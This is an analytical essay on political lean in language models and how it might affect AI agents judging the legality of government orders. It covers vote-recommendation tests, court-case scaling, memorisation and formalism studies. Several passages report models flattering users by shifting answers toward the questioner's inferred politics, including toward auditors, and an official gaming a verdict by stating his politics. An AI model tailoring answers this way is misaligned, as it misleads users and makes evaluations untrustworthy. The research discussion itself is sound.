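In October 2026, Convovo, a research and design studio, asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in hundreds of races in the American midterm elections and told them not to hedge. GPT chose Democrats 97 per cent of the time, while Grok chose Republicans 92 per cent of the time, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026).

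Those percentages exclude refusals. 林 (2026) reports the counts in the Chinese-language *AI也有政黨傾向？*. Each model gave 1,437 answers, three for each of 479 races. GPT named a major-party candidate in 1,111 answers (1,082 Democrats) and Grok in 1,038 (952 Republicans). Both models could search the web in this test. When Convovo turned search off and listed the candidates with their parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 races and GPT in 43. These figures alone don't show which change made Grok stop answering, though Convovo also ran a version that only turned search off.

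The ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps declined to answer the same question. According to a Ukrainian report, *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026), OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface with a prompt that demanded a recommendation. The objection is fair when applied to what voters see, but weaker when applied to government, because an agency that builds its own AI agent would probably use the developer interface too.

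Older evidence on Grok is mixed. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) cites some evaluations that put Grok with the left-leaning majority and another in which it was the only right-leaning model of eight. In the survey by Aldahoul and colleagues, Grok models were the most conservative on average but still on the Democratic side. Differences in the tests and in the versions of Grok explain some of this variation. Timoneda recounts that xAI, Grok's developer, presented Grok as an alternative to assistants the company considered too "woke", and that by 2025 xAI had moved Grok's answers to the right on a fixed set of questions. A lean to the left is therefore common but not inevitable, and a government could end up with a model that leans differently by changing supplier or installing an update.

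### When the questioner's politics change

All of these tests assume that a model's answers reflect only the model itself. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) challenge that assumption in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*. A model is sycophantic when it tends to adapt its answers to what the user seems to think. Models may acquire this tendency in post-training, because human raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. If a model also adapts to the researcher testing it, its score partly measures what it has inferred about the researcher.

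In April 2026 researchers put three standard sets of political questions to six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and collected 30,990 responses. All six leaned left when the questions came without an introduction. The researchers then took the 500 survey questions that most divided Democrats from Republicans and put one sentence before them, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question," without changing the questions or answer options.

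| Who seems to be asking | Questions on which the model's answer was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| No introduction | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

*The ranges cover the six models.*

All six models moved to the Republican side of the midline for the conservative and shifted much less for the progressive. On the researchers' main measure, which compares the model's answers with the spread of answers among each party's voters, the shift to the right was eight times as large as the shift to the left. The imbalance is smaller in simple percentages, with shifts of 28 to 62 points to the right and roughly 10 to 17 to the left.

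Törnberg and Schimmel think the models assume that an unidentified questioner expects left-leaning answers. In a follow-up on 30 questions, they asked the models which answer the questioner wanted to hear. The models picked the Democratic answer 75 per cent of the time for an unidentified questioner, 87 per cent for the progressive and 19 per cent for the conservative. When asked to describe the unidentified questioner, the models nearly always suggested a researcher, pollster or academic. Introducing the questioner as a university researcher left the answers almost unchanged, which fits this explanation.

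At least part of the result may have a simpler explanation. A model that already gives the Democratic answer three times out of four has little room to move left and a lot of room to move right. This fits the data, in which the models with the strongest initial lean moved least for the progressive and furthest for the conservative. Törnberg and Schimmel use the same pattern to argue against a fixed ideology, because they think one should have made the most left-leaning models resist the conservative's introduction. But a model that starts further left can also move further right, so with six models this correlation doesn't settle much.

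A model might also read the introduction as an instruction, taking "as a conservative Republican" as a request for a conservative answer, much as a speechwriter would. The answers to the follow-up questions are some evidence against this, since the models named a preferred answer even without an instruction. But these reports may not reflect what produced the answers, and a model asked what someone wants to hear may just name the answer it was about to give. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that some instruction-following is probably involved.

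They do not dismiss the original lean as an artefact. When they introduced the questioner as an ordinary American, a student or a retiree, the answers changed far less than when they introduced the questioner as a conservative. So a lean remains when the questioner has no obvious politics, but it can disappear or reverse when the questioner is openly conservative.

Later experiments show that this adjustment differs between models. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested how 13 models responded to a description of the user's political group and, separately, to an opinion the user had expressed. A model that yielded easily to one did not necessarily yield to the other. Giving a model a political persona changed its starting position but had little effect on how far the user could move it.

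Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations with newer systems, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3, in which scripted users revealed their politics through small talk. On abortion, GPT adapted to users on both sides, while Grok adapted only to conservatives. Claude took a position 35 per cent of the time when talking to strongly conservative users and almost never with anyone else, but it did not move towards their views. Google's Gemma refused everyone. An average score would hide most of these differences, because a system that refuses everyone and one that agrees with everyone can both score as centrist on average.

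On climate change and Nazism, by contrast, five of the six systems gave every user the same firm answer. If legal questions work similarly, who is asking should matter little when an order is manifestly unlawful and more when its legality is contested. This extrapolates from two topics, but if it holds, the danger is greatest with contested orders, where it would be hardest to notice because lawyers themselves disagree.

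### Personalised answers in real accounts

The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a Princeton audit of how ChatGPT answers political questions when users don't state their party, as most people don't. In the last days before the November midterms, 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races let the researchers send political questions through their accounts. The researchers asked each question twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI models, which were not told which answers had used the memory, rated the answers from −3 (favouring the Democratic side) to +3 (favouring the Republican side).

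In a preliminary analysis, answers with memory on moved towards the user's own party by a small amount, 0.10 standard deviations on average. Individual shifts could be much larger. One Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 without memory and −3 with it. ChatGPT openly recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, and the slant came mostly from what the answers emphasised.

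The Princeton audit suggests that the effect in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment is near the upper end of what occurs in everyday use. A declared party identity can reverse a model's answers, while political cues in a user's past conversations usually shift them only slightly. The two studies used different models and questions, so the comparison is rough, but the difference in size is large.

### When the questioner is a government official

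An AI agent in a federal department would have plenty of clues about who was asking. Its instructions might name the department and the department's current priorities, and a political appointee might have signed its orders. The agent could infer from the date alone which party held the White House.

If the agent adapted to those clues as the models in the April experiment did, its answers would move to the right under a Republican administration and stay on the left under a Democratic one. It might then treat the two parties more equally, but it would be a poor check on either, because it would be most lenient towards whichever party was giving it orders.

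An agent that saw only the text of an order, with no sign of who sent it, might instead show the default lean that the surveys measure. Two agents built on the same model could then reach different verdicts on the same contested order because one knew more about its employer. An official who understood this could also try to get a more favourable verdict by adding a sentence about his politics, without changing the order itself.

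These predictions come from experiments about opinions, and a model may have less room to adjust its answer to a question of law than to one about taxes or abortion. Still, they are a reason for caution about any single figure for a model's lean. A score from an anonymous questionnaire could overstate how much a Republican administration's own system would hinder it, and would be weak evidence of how the same system would answer a lawyer suing that administration.

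## How models decide Supreme Court and other constitutional cases

Most models lean left when asked for their opinions, but a judgment about legality is supposed to rest on the law. Researchers have tested whether the lean carries over by giving models real constitutional cases and comparing their answers with the judges' votes. This is difficult because judges' votes aren't labelled as liberal or conservative, and the outcome of a famous case may appear many times in a model's training data.

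### Justices and models on one scale

Political scientists often use a statistical method called ideal-point scaling to place judges from left to right. It uses only data on who voted with whom, so nobody has to read the cases or decide which side was liberal. Suppose Justices Sotomayor and Kagan nearly always vote together, Justices Thomas and Alito nearly always vote together, and the two pairs often disagree. The method puts the pairs at opposite ends of a line. A justice who joins each pair about half the time goes in the middle.

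In a common version, the probability that a justice votes for a given side is

Φ(*β* × *θ* − *α*)

where *θ* is the justice's position on the line, which stays the same from case to case. The other two numbers belong to the case. *β* measures how much the vote depends on position, and *α* makes one side more or less attractive to everyone. Φ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If *β* is 1 and *α* is 0, a justice at +1 votes for that side 84 per cent of the time, a justice at 0 does so half the time, and a justice at −1 does so 16 per cent of the time. In a unanimous case *β* is close to zero, so the case reveals almost nothing about anyone's position. The computer looks for the positions and case values that make the actual votes most probable.

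Aldahoul and colleagues used this method in the same paper as their voter survey. They collected 1,749 cases that the Supreme Court decided between 2006 and 2026. They told each model to pretend to be a Supreme Court judge, gave it a description of the case, and allowed only the answers "Side A", "Side B" and "Neither", with occasional changes of wording. They then used the models' answers and the justices' votes to place 40 models and 16 justices on the same line, with Antonin Scalia marking the conservative end and Ruth Bader Ginsburg the liberal end.

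Every model on the scale fell to the left of Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Kennedy, whom the paper describes as moderate conservatives. GLM 5 Turbo, Qwen 3.5 35B, Nemotron 3 120B and GPT 5.4 Mini came closest to the centre. Four models were further left than Justice Jackson: Calme 3.3 3B, Phi 3.5 Mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B. The scale has only 32 models because the researchers left out those that answered "Neither" in more than half of the cases.

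A simpler comparison by Aldahoul and colleagues showed much less skew. Most models agreed with justices appointed by Democratic presidents about as often as they agreed with Republican appointees. The paper's explanation is that many Supreme Court decisions are unanimous or close to it, so anyone who agrees with one group usually agrees with the other.

That is surely part of it, but a model that chose sides at random would also agree equally with both groups. Another of the paper's measures suggests that something like this may be happening. It records whether a model's answer matched the usual vote of the Republican appointees or the Democratic ones, and the typical model's answers split no more unevenly than about 55 to 45. Aldahoul and colleagues say models' votes scatter on court cases because the text rarely shows which side is conservative. Equal agreement is therefore weak evidence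 that the models judge impartially.

### What else could put a model on the left

Roberts and Kennedy are a demanding benchmark. Republican appointees held a majority on the Court for the whole period except about 14 months after Scalia's death in February 2016, when the Court was evenly split. Kennedy often cast the deciding vote until he retired in 2018. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 study by Jessee and colleagues, which found that the Court had taken a more conservative position than the American public. A model in the middle of public opinion would therefore appear somewhat left of center on a scale of justices.

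The scale also puts Justices Gorsuch, Barrett and Kavanaugh closer to the centre than Roberts and Kennedy, which is odd because most people who follow the Court would place Gorsuch to the right of Kennedy. One possible reason is that the models supplied most of the data, so the line that best separates all the respondents may partly reflect how the models differ from one another. Forty models answering 1,749 cases produce about 70,000 answers, while the researchers had individual justices' votes for only 1,444 of the cases, or at most 13,000 votes.

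The four models at the liberal end are all small, and one of them, Llama 3.2 1B, is the smallest in the study. When Aldahoul and colleagues reordered the answer options on survey questions and bills, its agreement with its own earlier answers was close to chance. On court cases, however, its agreement was 0.96 out of a possible 1, so random noise does not explain its liberal position there. Its consistent answers may still not reflect a political leaning. The check reordered only the answer options, so it would miss a tendency to favour whichever side the case description presents more fully.

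GLM 5 Turbo and Nemotron 3 were among the four most liberal models on the voter survey but among the four nearest the centre on court cases. This is evidence against the idea that political opinions drive the verdicts. If the opinions they expressed on healthcare and climate had shaped their legal answers, both models should have been at the liberal end again. The evidence is weak because it comes from two models at the extremes of two rankings, and a correlation across all the models would be a better test.

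Differences in how many case outcomes the models memorized could account for some of the spread. Suppose the conservative side won 70 out of 100 divided cases. A model that had memorized every outcome would side with the conservatives 70 times, while a model that guessed at random would do so about 50 times. The second model would look more liberal even if neither had a political leaning. Larger models tend to memorize more of their training text, which fits the pattern of small models on the left and mostly bigger ones near the centre.

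### Remembering the outcome

After a Supreme Court decision, the opinions are published online, followed by news reports, law-firm summaries, textbook extracts and students' notes. Many of these texts describe the facts and then state who won, so a model trained to predict them can name the winner when a question presents the same facts. Recalling the outcome in this way, instead of reasoning about the case, is called memorisation. The model may still write a persuasive legal argument, because its training text contains many arguments for the side that won.

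In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested ten recent models on 110 Supreme Court cases from their benchmark, LePhilBench. Each case had one majority opinion and one dissent. In one condition, the models saw only a summary of the facts and a yes-or-no legal question. Their answers matched the Court's in 91 per cent of cases on average. Claude Opus 5 matched it most often, at 97 per cent, and Qwen3.7-Flash least often, at 77 per cent. Always giving the more common of the two answers would have matched the Court in 57 per cent of cases.

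Zheng and colleagues conclude, probably correctly, that the models mostly recall the Court's decision. In each of these cases at least one justice dissented after months with the full briefs. It would be surprising if a model could work out the majority's view nine times out of ten from only a short statement of the facts. The smaller versions of Qwen also did worse than the largest one, as one would expect if they had memorized less.

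It isn't proof, because larger models also reason better and the majority's position may often be the stronger one. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that memory and reasoning can both contribute to an answer and are hard to separate. They suggest testing models on unfamiliar cases.

Research on other courts makes memorisation more plausible. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) uses 30 free-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Early experiments showed that models had memorised cases, especially heavily discussed ones, so the researchers chose recent cases to reduce overlap with the training data. In the United States, disputes over a president's powers are among the most heavily discussed cases, so correct answers on them are among the least informative about how a model would judge a new presidential order.

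A description can also reveal the outcome to a model that has never seen the case. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) examined programs that predict UK Employment Tribunal decisions and found that an apparently accurate one could rely heavily on a few phrases that revealed the result. When the researchers removed such phrases from the training data, performance recovered almost to its earlier level, so the shortcut had hidden some real predictive ability. Summaries of Supreme Court cases carry a similar risk if their writers know who won, because hindsight affects which facts they include.

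#### Whether the two results conflict

Aldahoul and colleagues found models to the left of Roberts, while Zheng and colleagues found models that nearly always agreed with the Court. These findings can both be true because of how Zheng and colleagues built their test set. They used recent cases in which each of eleven justices had written five majority opinions and five dissents. Conservative justices therefore dissented in many of the cases, and agreeing with the Court in those cases can mean agreeing with its liberals. A 91 per cent match with the Court is thus weak evidence of whether a model leans left or right.

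There is still some tension between the two studies. If the models in the larger experiment had also recalled the outcomes, they should have matched the Republican appointees more often than the Democratic ones in divided cases, since the Republican appointees nearly always had the votes to win. Instead, their answers split almost evenly between the two groups. Zheng and colleagues tested newer models, which may remember more. They also asked a plain legal question, which may be more likely to prompt recall than a choice between "Side A" and "Side B". Running the same models on both sets of cases would show which explanation is right.

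Neither study closely resembles the situation of an AI agent that receives a new executive order. No court has ruled on the order, so the model has no outcome to recall. If recall hides a political lean on old cases, the lean could first appear on new ones. The high agreement in LePhilBench is therefore not evidence for or against skew.

### Forecasts of undecided cases

Memory is much less of a problem when the Court has not yet ruled. *Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) evaluated forecasts by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 for every case argued in the term that began in October 2025. Legalytics, a newsletter on court statistics, counted 56 signed decisions and 495 individual votes in that term's argued cases, which indicates the test's approximate size.

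The models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but much of their accuracy on individual justices came from predicting the Court's usual ideological alignment, which requires no analysis of the case. They also predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court resolved on narrow, often technical grounds.

This result is not evidence of a lean to the left, because a model that expects the six Republican appointees to outvote the other three is making a prediction, and it might answer differently if asked what the law requires. The result does suggest another way for politics to enter a legal judgment. A model that treats a prominent case as a contest between left and right will miss that the outcome may depend on whether the plaintiff was entitled to sue, or on the wording of one clause.

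The finding matters for the design of law-following AI. O'Keefe and colleagues consider an agent that predicts what a court would decide instead of reasoning to its own conclusion. If that agent relied too much on the justices' politics, it might expect the present Court to side with Republican presidents and against Democratic ones in contested cases. This skew would be the opposite of the one the opinion surveys suggest, and a change in the Court's membership could reverse it without any change in the law.

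### Legal disputes in the training text

Xu and colleagues investigated where models' answers to legal disputes come from. They used 32 Supreme Court cases that Jessee and colleagues had turned into survey questions, each answered by at least 1,500 members of the public. One question was whether states may prohibit large religious gatherings during the pandemic despite the First Amendment's protection of religion. The Court had ruled against the state, and 77 per cent of Republicans agreed with the ruling, compared with 29 per cent of Democrats.

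Eight models answered each question 30 times in six different wordings. To measure the slant of the training text, the researchers searched five large public collections for documents about each dispute. For a case on lethal injection, they found 206 documents in the Dolma collection. Another model, Llama 3 70B, rated each document from 1 to 5 on how strongly it supported or opposed the Court's decision. The researchers checked a sample of 80 documents by hand and found reasonable agreement with the model's ratings (a rank correlation of 0.68).

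The best evidence comes from OLMo, because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, published Dolma, the collection it was trained on. Across the 32 cases, the answers of OLMo's two versions correlated with the slant of the Dolma documents at 0.63 and 0.57. For most of the eight models, answers did not correlate significantly with the opinions of the surveyed public or of either party's supporters. Llama 3 70B was an exception. Its answers correlated with the opinions of Democratic respondents at 0.48 and with the slant of a collection resembling its training data at 0.53. The difference between those two correlations was not statistically significant.

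On these disputes, most of the models' answers were closer to what people had written about the case than to the views of Democratic voters, whereas in the voter survey every model fell on the Democratic side. The wording of the questions may be part of the reason. Each one mentions a legal ground, such as the First Amendment, but then asks "What do you think?", which puts it somewhere between an opinion poll and a legal judgment.

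With only 32 cases, the measured correlation of 0.63 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.36 to 0.80. Llama 3 70B both rated the documents and was one of the models tested, so any bias it has could affect both sides of the comparison. Documents about a decided case also usually report the decision, and many defend it, so a model that had learned the slant of the commentary could give similar answers to one that had memorised who won.

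Xu and colleagues also looked at post-training data and found no significant correlation with the models' answers. This seems to conflict with Aldahoul and colleagues' finding that post-training moved three model families to the left on the voter survey. Both findings may be correct if a model's general political opinions depend more on post-training, while its answers about specific cases depend more on what it has read about them. The training text would contain no commentary on a new executive order, but it would probably contain a great deal about the president who signed it.

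### GPT-4 and the Italian Constitutional Court

An experiment on GPT-4, a much older model, found a clearer lean. In *Legal Minds, Algorithmic Decisions*, Bignotti and Camassa (2024) gave the model the background to 17 rulings of the Italian Constitutional Court from 1975 to 2023. The cases concerned assisted reproduction, same-sex parents, abortion and the end of life. In each, an applicant argued that a law violated the constitution, and the State, when it took part, defended the law.

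GPT-4 wrote a constitutional argument five times for each case. Bignotti and Camassa then measured how far its arguments were from those of the applicant, the State and the Court. To do this, they trained a program that turns text into lists of numbers to place compatible legal arguments close together and opposing ones far apart. A larger distance means more disagreement. GPT-4's average distance was between 0.20 and 0.29 from the applicant, about 0.4 from the Court and about 0.65 from the State.

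Memorisation cannot easily explain this pattern. When the Court had rejected the applicant's challenge, GPT-4 was still much closer to the applicant (a distance of 0.24) than to the Court (0.53). A model that repeated remembered outcomes would have moved towards the Court. The researchers also noticed that GPT-4 often argued for one value without considering the others. On embryo research, for example, it did not weigh the protection of embryos against the advance of science.

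Bignotti and Camassa describe the result as a preference for progressive readings of the constitution. That may be right, but in these cases the applicant generally took the progressive position and the State the conservative one. A model that tended to side with whoever challenges the government, or to accept the complaint as framed in the question, would have produced the same results. The researchers tried to reduce the effect of framing with a shorter description of each case, but that version still contained the constitutional question as the challenger had posed it. Separating these explanations would require cases in which conservatives challenged a progressive law.

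### Giving a model an ideology

The studies described so far measure a model's existing lean. Another approach is to assign a model an ideology and see whether its verdicts change. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) did this with simulated jurors. Wu used GPT-5.4 to write 500 fictional, deliberately debatable American criminal cases, which a practising lawyer reviewed. In one, a woman fatally stabs her partner during a fight and says she feared for her life and her child's.

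Twenty models each played twelve jurors. Every juror had a biography and a political score from −5 (most conservative) to +5 (most liberal). The model read this profile before the case, then chose between acquittal and a list of possible charges. A legal expert had rated the severity of each charge from 0 to 15.

Simulated conservative jurors gave harsher verdicts than neutral ones, and liberal jurors gave the most lenient. This pattern was clear across the models, and strong conservatives were always the harshest group. Wu notes that studies of human jurors have found a similar difference. The simulated jurors were also generally more lenient towards defendants whose background suited their own politics. A defendant's courtroom statement had far less effect, leaving roughly 70 to 80 per cent of verdicts unchanged in most models.

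The experiment shows that assigning a model an ideology can change its verdict when the facts and available charges stay the same, but not that a model's own lean has this effect. A model given the biography of a conservative juror may be imitating one, since its training text contains plenty of information about how such jurors behave. The biographies also included jobs, neighbourhoods and families, so the jurors differed in more than ideology. The task also differs from deciding constitutional cases, because jurors decide what happened and who is to blame, while a judge usually decides what the law means.

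Zheng and colleagues ran a comparable experiment with judges. They gave the models a profile of an unnamed justice, summarising the justice's earlier opinions on fourteen dimensions, such as whether the justice preferred strict rules or practical consequences and how far the justice deferred to the government. The models then had to predict how that justice had answered the legal question. They gave the dissenter's answer 9 per cent of the time without a profile and 41 per cent of the time with a dissenter's profile. Even with that profile, they gave the majority's answer in most cases, which suggests that it often failed to override the outcome they remembered.

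The dimension closest to party politics, which covers conservative and liberal views of government, made little difference. In a version that gave more weight to recent opinions, the full profile raised overall accuracy by about 12 percentage points, and a profile without the political dimension still raised it by about 10. The other dimensions may carry some of the same information, since conservative justices tend to share both political views and certain legal theories. Still, a description of legal philosophy can change a model's verdict substantially without explicitly mentioning politics. A government department could produce a doctrine effect in its own AI agent just by describing the kind of judge it wanted the agent to resemble.

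### Liberal outcomes and outcomes against a president

A model could lean left on a scale of Supreme Court justices without being harder on Republican presidents than on Democratic ones, because many of the Court's cases don't involve a president's policies. In a criminal case, for example, the liberal position usually favours the defendant, whichever party controls the government prosecuting him. A model that sides with defendants would therefore score as liberal without favouring either party.

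The mismatch also affects cases about presidential power. The Court's three Democratic appointees voted against President Trump's tariffs in 2026, joined by three conservative justices, two of whom Trump had appointed (Bremmer, *What the Supreme Court's tariff ruling really changed*). In the 2023 student-debt case, the three Democratic appointees voted for President Biden's position and the six Republican appointees voted against it. Ideal-point scaling therefore treats a vote against the president as left-leaning in the tariff case and right-leaning in the student-debt case.

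| Verdict on Biden's debt relief | Verdict on Trump's tariffs | Where these two votes point on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful | Unlawful | Towards the middle |
| Lawful | Lawful | Towards the middle |
| Lawful | Unlawful | Left |
| Unlawful | Lawful | Right |

A model that ruled against both presidents and a model that ruled for both would look equally moderate, even though they treat presidential power in opposite ways. A model that allowed debt relief but not tariffs would look liberal, which might reflect a preference for Democratic presidents or a legal judgment that the student-loan statute was broad enough and the tariff statute was not.

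A better measure would count votes for and against the government. SCOTUSblog calculates how often each justice voted for the federal government when it was a party to the case, using the same database that supplied most of the votes in Aldahoul and colleagues' study. Epstein and Posner used similar data to find that justices favoured the president who had appointed them. Researchers could calculate the same figure for a model under each administration since 2006 and compare it with the justices' figure in the same cases. The comparison would partly account for any difference in the strength of the administrations' cases. It would still be imperfect, because the government's lawyers also defend old statutes and routine prosecutions in which the president has no particular interest.

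The published experiments do not provide this figure. Aldahoul, Zheng, Xu and their colleagues do not report separate results for their cases about a president's powers. The term that Stillwell and Harrington studied includes the tariff case and other disputes over Trump's authority, but their models forecast what the justices would do rather than deciding whether the president had acted lawfully.

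The Economist's SCOTUSbot, an AI tool, has predicted that Donald Trump would lose two Supreme Court cases about presidential power. It bases its predictions on a "digital twin" of each justice, built from the justice's votes, speeches and writings. One case was about whether Trump could dismiss Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, under a statute that allows removal only "for cause". The bot predicted he would lose by 7–2 or 6–3, according to The Economist's *How the Supreme Court both checks and empowers Donald Trump*. It also predicted he would lose his case on birthright citizenship, according to the Washington Examiner's *Sonia Sotomayor says AI foreseeing Supreme Court rulings ‘shows we’re way too predictable’*.

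A tool that assumed a conservative Court would side with a Republican president would have predicted the opposite in both cases. The bot's predictions evidently depended on more than party, perhaps on the justices' views on the particular legal question. But both cases involve the same president, and without a comparable case from a Democratic administration, they cannot show whether a model treats presidents of both parties alike.

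## Rule-following and deference as limits on the lean

Formalism means deciding by the applicable rule and ignoring sympathy and consequences, which could keep a model's political opinions out of its legality judgments. A formalist judge who thinks a border fence is a waste of money still rules it legal if the statute authorizes it. In several experiments, language models have been more formalist than human judges. These results are the main reason to doubt that a political lean has much effect on legality judgments.

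### Sympathy and precedent in a war-crimes appeal

Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn tested whether judges follow the law or their sympathies. They gave 31 American federal judges a simulated appeal based on a real case from the war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, varying whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. The judges responded more to the defendant's character than to the precedent, though in principle only the precedent should have mattered.

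Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, ran the same experiment on GPT-4o. Precedent strongly affected its decisions and sympathy did not, as with law students. They then tried to make the model behave more like a judge. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary of the study, they describe asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and, in another version, telling it to consider sympathy. GPT-4o acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

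Posner and Saran count this against the model, because they think experienced judges know when a precedent would produce an unjust result. But the students' habit of following precedent is attractive in a system that checks government orders, because an official who asks whether an order is lawful usually doesn't want the answer to include sympathy for the people it affects.

The experiment compared verdicts, so GPT-4o's formalism was more than a style of writing. But its indifference to a sympathetic defendant is weak evidence that it would be indifferent to politics. Law students learn to set aside sympathy for a defendant, whereas a political preference may be harder to set aside because it can affect which reading of a statute seems natural. The resulting opinion would still cite only legal reasons.

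### A car accident in Kansas or Nebraska

Posner and Saran's second experiment, *Silicon Formalism*, compared GPT-5 with 61 judges on a more technical question. A car accident happened in either Kansas or Nebraska, and a judge in either Wyoming or South Dakota had to decide which state's law applied. Wyoming applies the law of the state where the accident happened, while South Dakota applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute, a test that calls for more judgment.

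GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the legally correct answer every time under both approaches, although some other models made mistakes. The judges made errors under both approaches. They were somewhat more likely to follow the law under Wyoming's approach than under South Dakota's, but the difference was not statistically significant.

University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes an explanation Posner offered in an April 2026 lecture. Models learn the "official story" of law from published opinions, which present each result as what the law required. A judge who felt sorry for a defendant seldom writes that down. Posner also warned that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its decision. The same training that teaches a model to decide by rules could therefore teach it to write a convincing rule-based opinion for either side.

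### Formalism in other models

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether this formalism extends beyond OpenAI's models. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. When Katz and Zamir told the models to follow the law, justice had little effect on their decisions. Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would do, made them somewhat less rigid, but still far more rigid than people.

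When Katz and Zamir told the models to decide on the basis of justice, the models disregarded the legal rules, while people balanced the rules against justice. So the models' formalism depends a good deal on their instructions. If a department tells its AI agent to refuse unlawful orders, the agent will probably behave much like the formalist models. But an agent told to refuse "abuses of power" may decide by what it considers just, and a political lean would have much more influence on that decision.

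The kind of model also matters. *JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 256 real criminal cases from 18 countries and had lawyers write three judgments for each: the court's actual decision, one that applied the statute without regard to circumstances, and one that relied on unsupported legal grounds. The study then gave 128 of the cases to different models and recorded which judgment each model's outcome came closest to.

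Four commercial models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, came closest to the court's decision in 84 to 94 per cent of cases. Of their 53 misses, 39 were closest to the rigid judgment. Three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, missed 185 times, and 125 of those misses were closest to the judgment on unsupported grounds. Some of the individual counts are small (GPT-5.6 missed only eight times), and sentencing a burglar is very different from reviewing an executive order. Still, a government department might prefer an open-weight model for security reasons, and would then have less reason to rely on formalism as a safeguard.

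Even a formalist model can get the law wrong. Vals AI's *LegalBench* lists 88.56 per cent as the best score on the benchmark's legal tasks on 1 October 2026, which means about one answer in nine was wrong. Such errors create a skew only if they affect one party's orders more often than the other's, and LegalBench does not measure that.

### Rules and standards

Formalism can keep politics out of a verdict only if the law supplies an answer, and some laws supply one much better than others. Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, fixes its content in advance, while a standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, leaves much of its content to whoever decides the case.

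Some federal limits on presidents are precise, while others require judgment. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act generally allows an acting official to serve for 210 days after a vacancy opens. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" before the president can use its powers. A model that ignores sympathy and consequences still has to decide which threats are extraordinary. If its training has led it to treat climate change as a graver danger than illegal immigration, it may accept a climate emergency more readily than an immigration emergency without departing from the statute's words.

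GPT-5 also made no mistakes in the South Dakota version of the car accident, which seems to contradict this. But South Dakota's courts have applied their standard to accidents for decades, so a model has plenty of precedents to follow. An emergency statute with few precedents would give a model much less guidance. Posner and Saran also counted any departure from the expected legal answer as an error, though they accepted that a judge who departs from it may be using the discretion a standard allows.

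A statute can also leave room for disagreement even when it contains no obvious standard. In the tariff case, Justices Gorsuch and Kavanaugh both claimed to be following the text and reached opposite conclusions about "regulate…importation". Formalism required each of them to give legal reasons, but it didn't determine the result. Models are not especially reliable with such wording. *Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) found that their interpretations of legal texts were unstable and poorly aligned with human judgments.

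### What models and people consider reasonable

Reasonableness is the most common standard in American law. It governs how quickly a shop must clean up a spill and, under the Fourth Amendment, how the police may search and detain people. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 500 people and 26 models for numerical answers to 25 questions of this kind. About half the people estimated the reasonable amount, and the rest estimated the ideal amount. Each model estimated the reasonable amount 20 times per question, without showing reasoning.

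The models' answers mostly stayed within the range of the human answers, but the models were more permissive than people on four questions about the government's power over individuals.

| Question | Median answer, people | Median answer, models |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a typical traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| GPS tracking of a suspect's car without a warrant | 1 day | 2 days |
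| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |

*The survey asked for the length of GPS tracking in weeks, but the paper reports these medians in days.*

Patel and colleagues describe the models as more favourable to the government, and note that this runs counter to findings of a liberal lean. If they are right, this suggests a different kind of limit on partisan skew, because a model that tends to accept the government's actions would raise fewer objections against presidents of either party.

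#### Whether the models favour the government or know the law

The largest gap may simply reflect existing law, since the models' median answer was 90 days. Under a federal statute, 8 U.S.C. 1231, the government has 90 days to remove someone after a removal order and must generally detain the person during that time. In *Zadvydas v. Davis* (2001), the Supreme Court treated six months of detention after a removal order as presumptively reasonable. A lawyer who answered "ten days" would be expressing a view about what the law should be.

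The models' answers on detention varied too widely for legal knowledge to explain all of them. At least half were 60 days or more from their median, while the typical human answer was 8 days from the human median. If every model had recalled the statute, nearly all of the answers would have been 90 days. Some answers may reflect the six-month period, and others may be guesses.

The wait before trial fits the same explanation fairly well. The federal Speedy Trial Act generally allows 30 days between arrest and indictment and another 70 before trial, or about 14 weeks in total. The models' 12 weeks are much closer to that than the public's 6.

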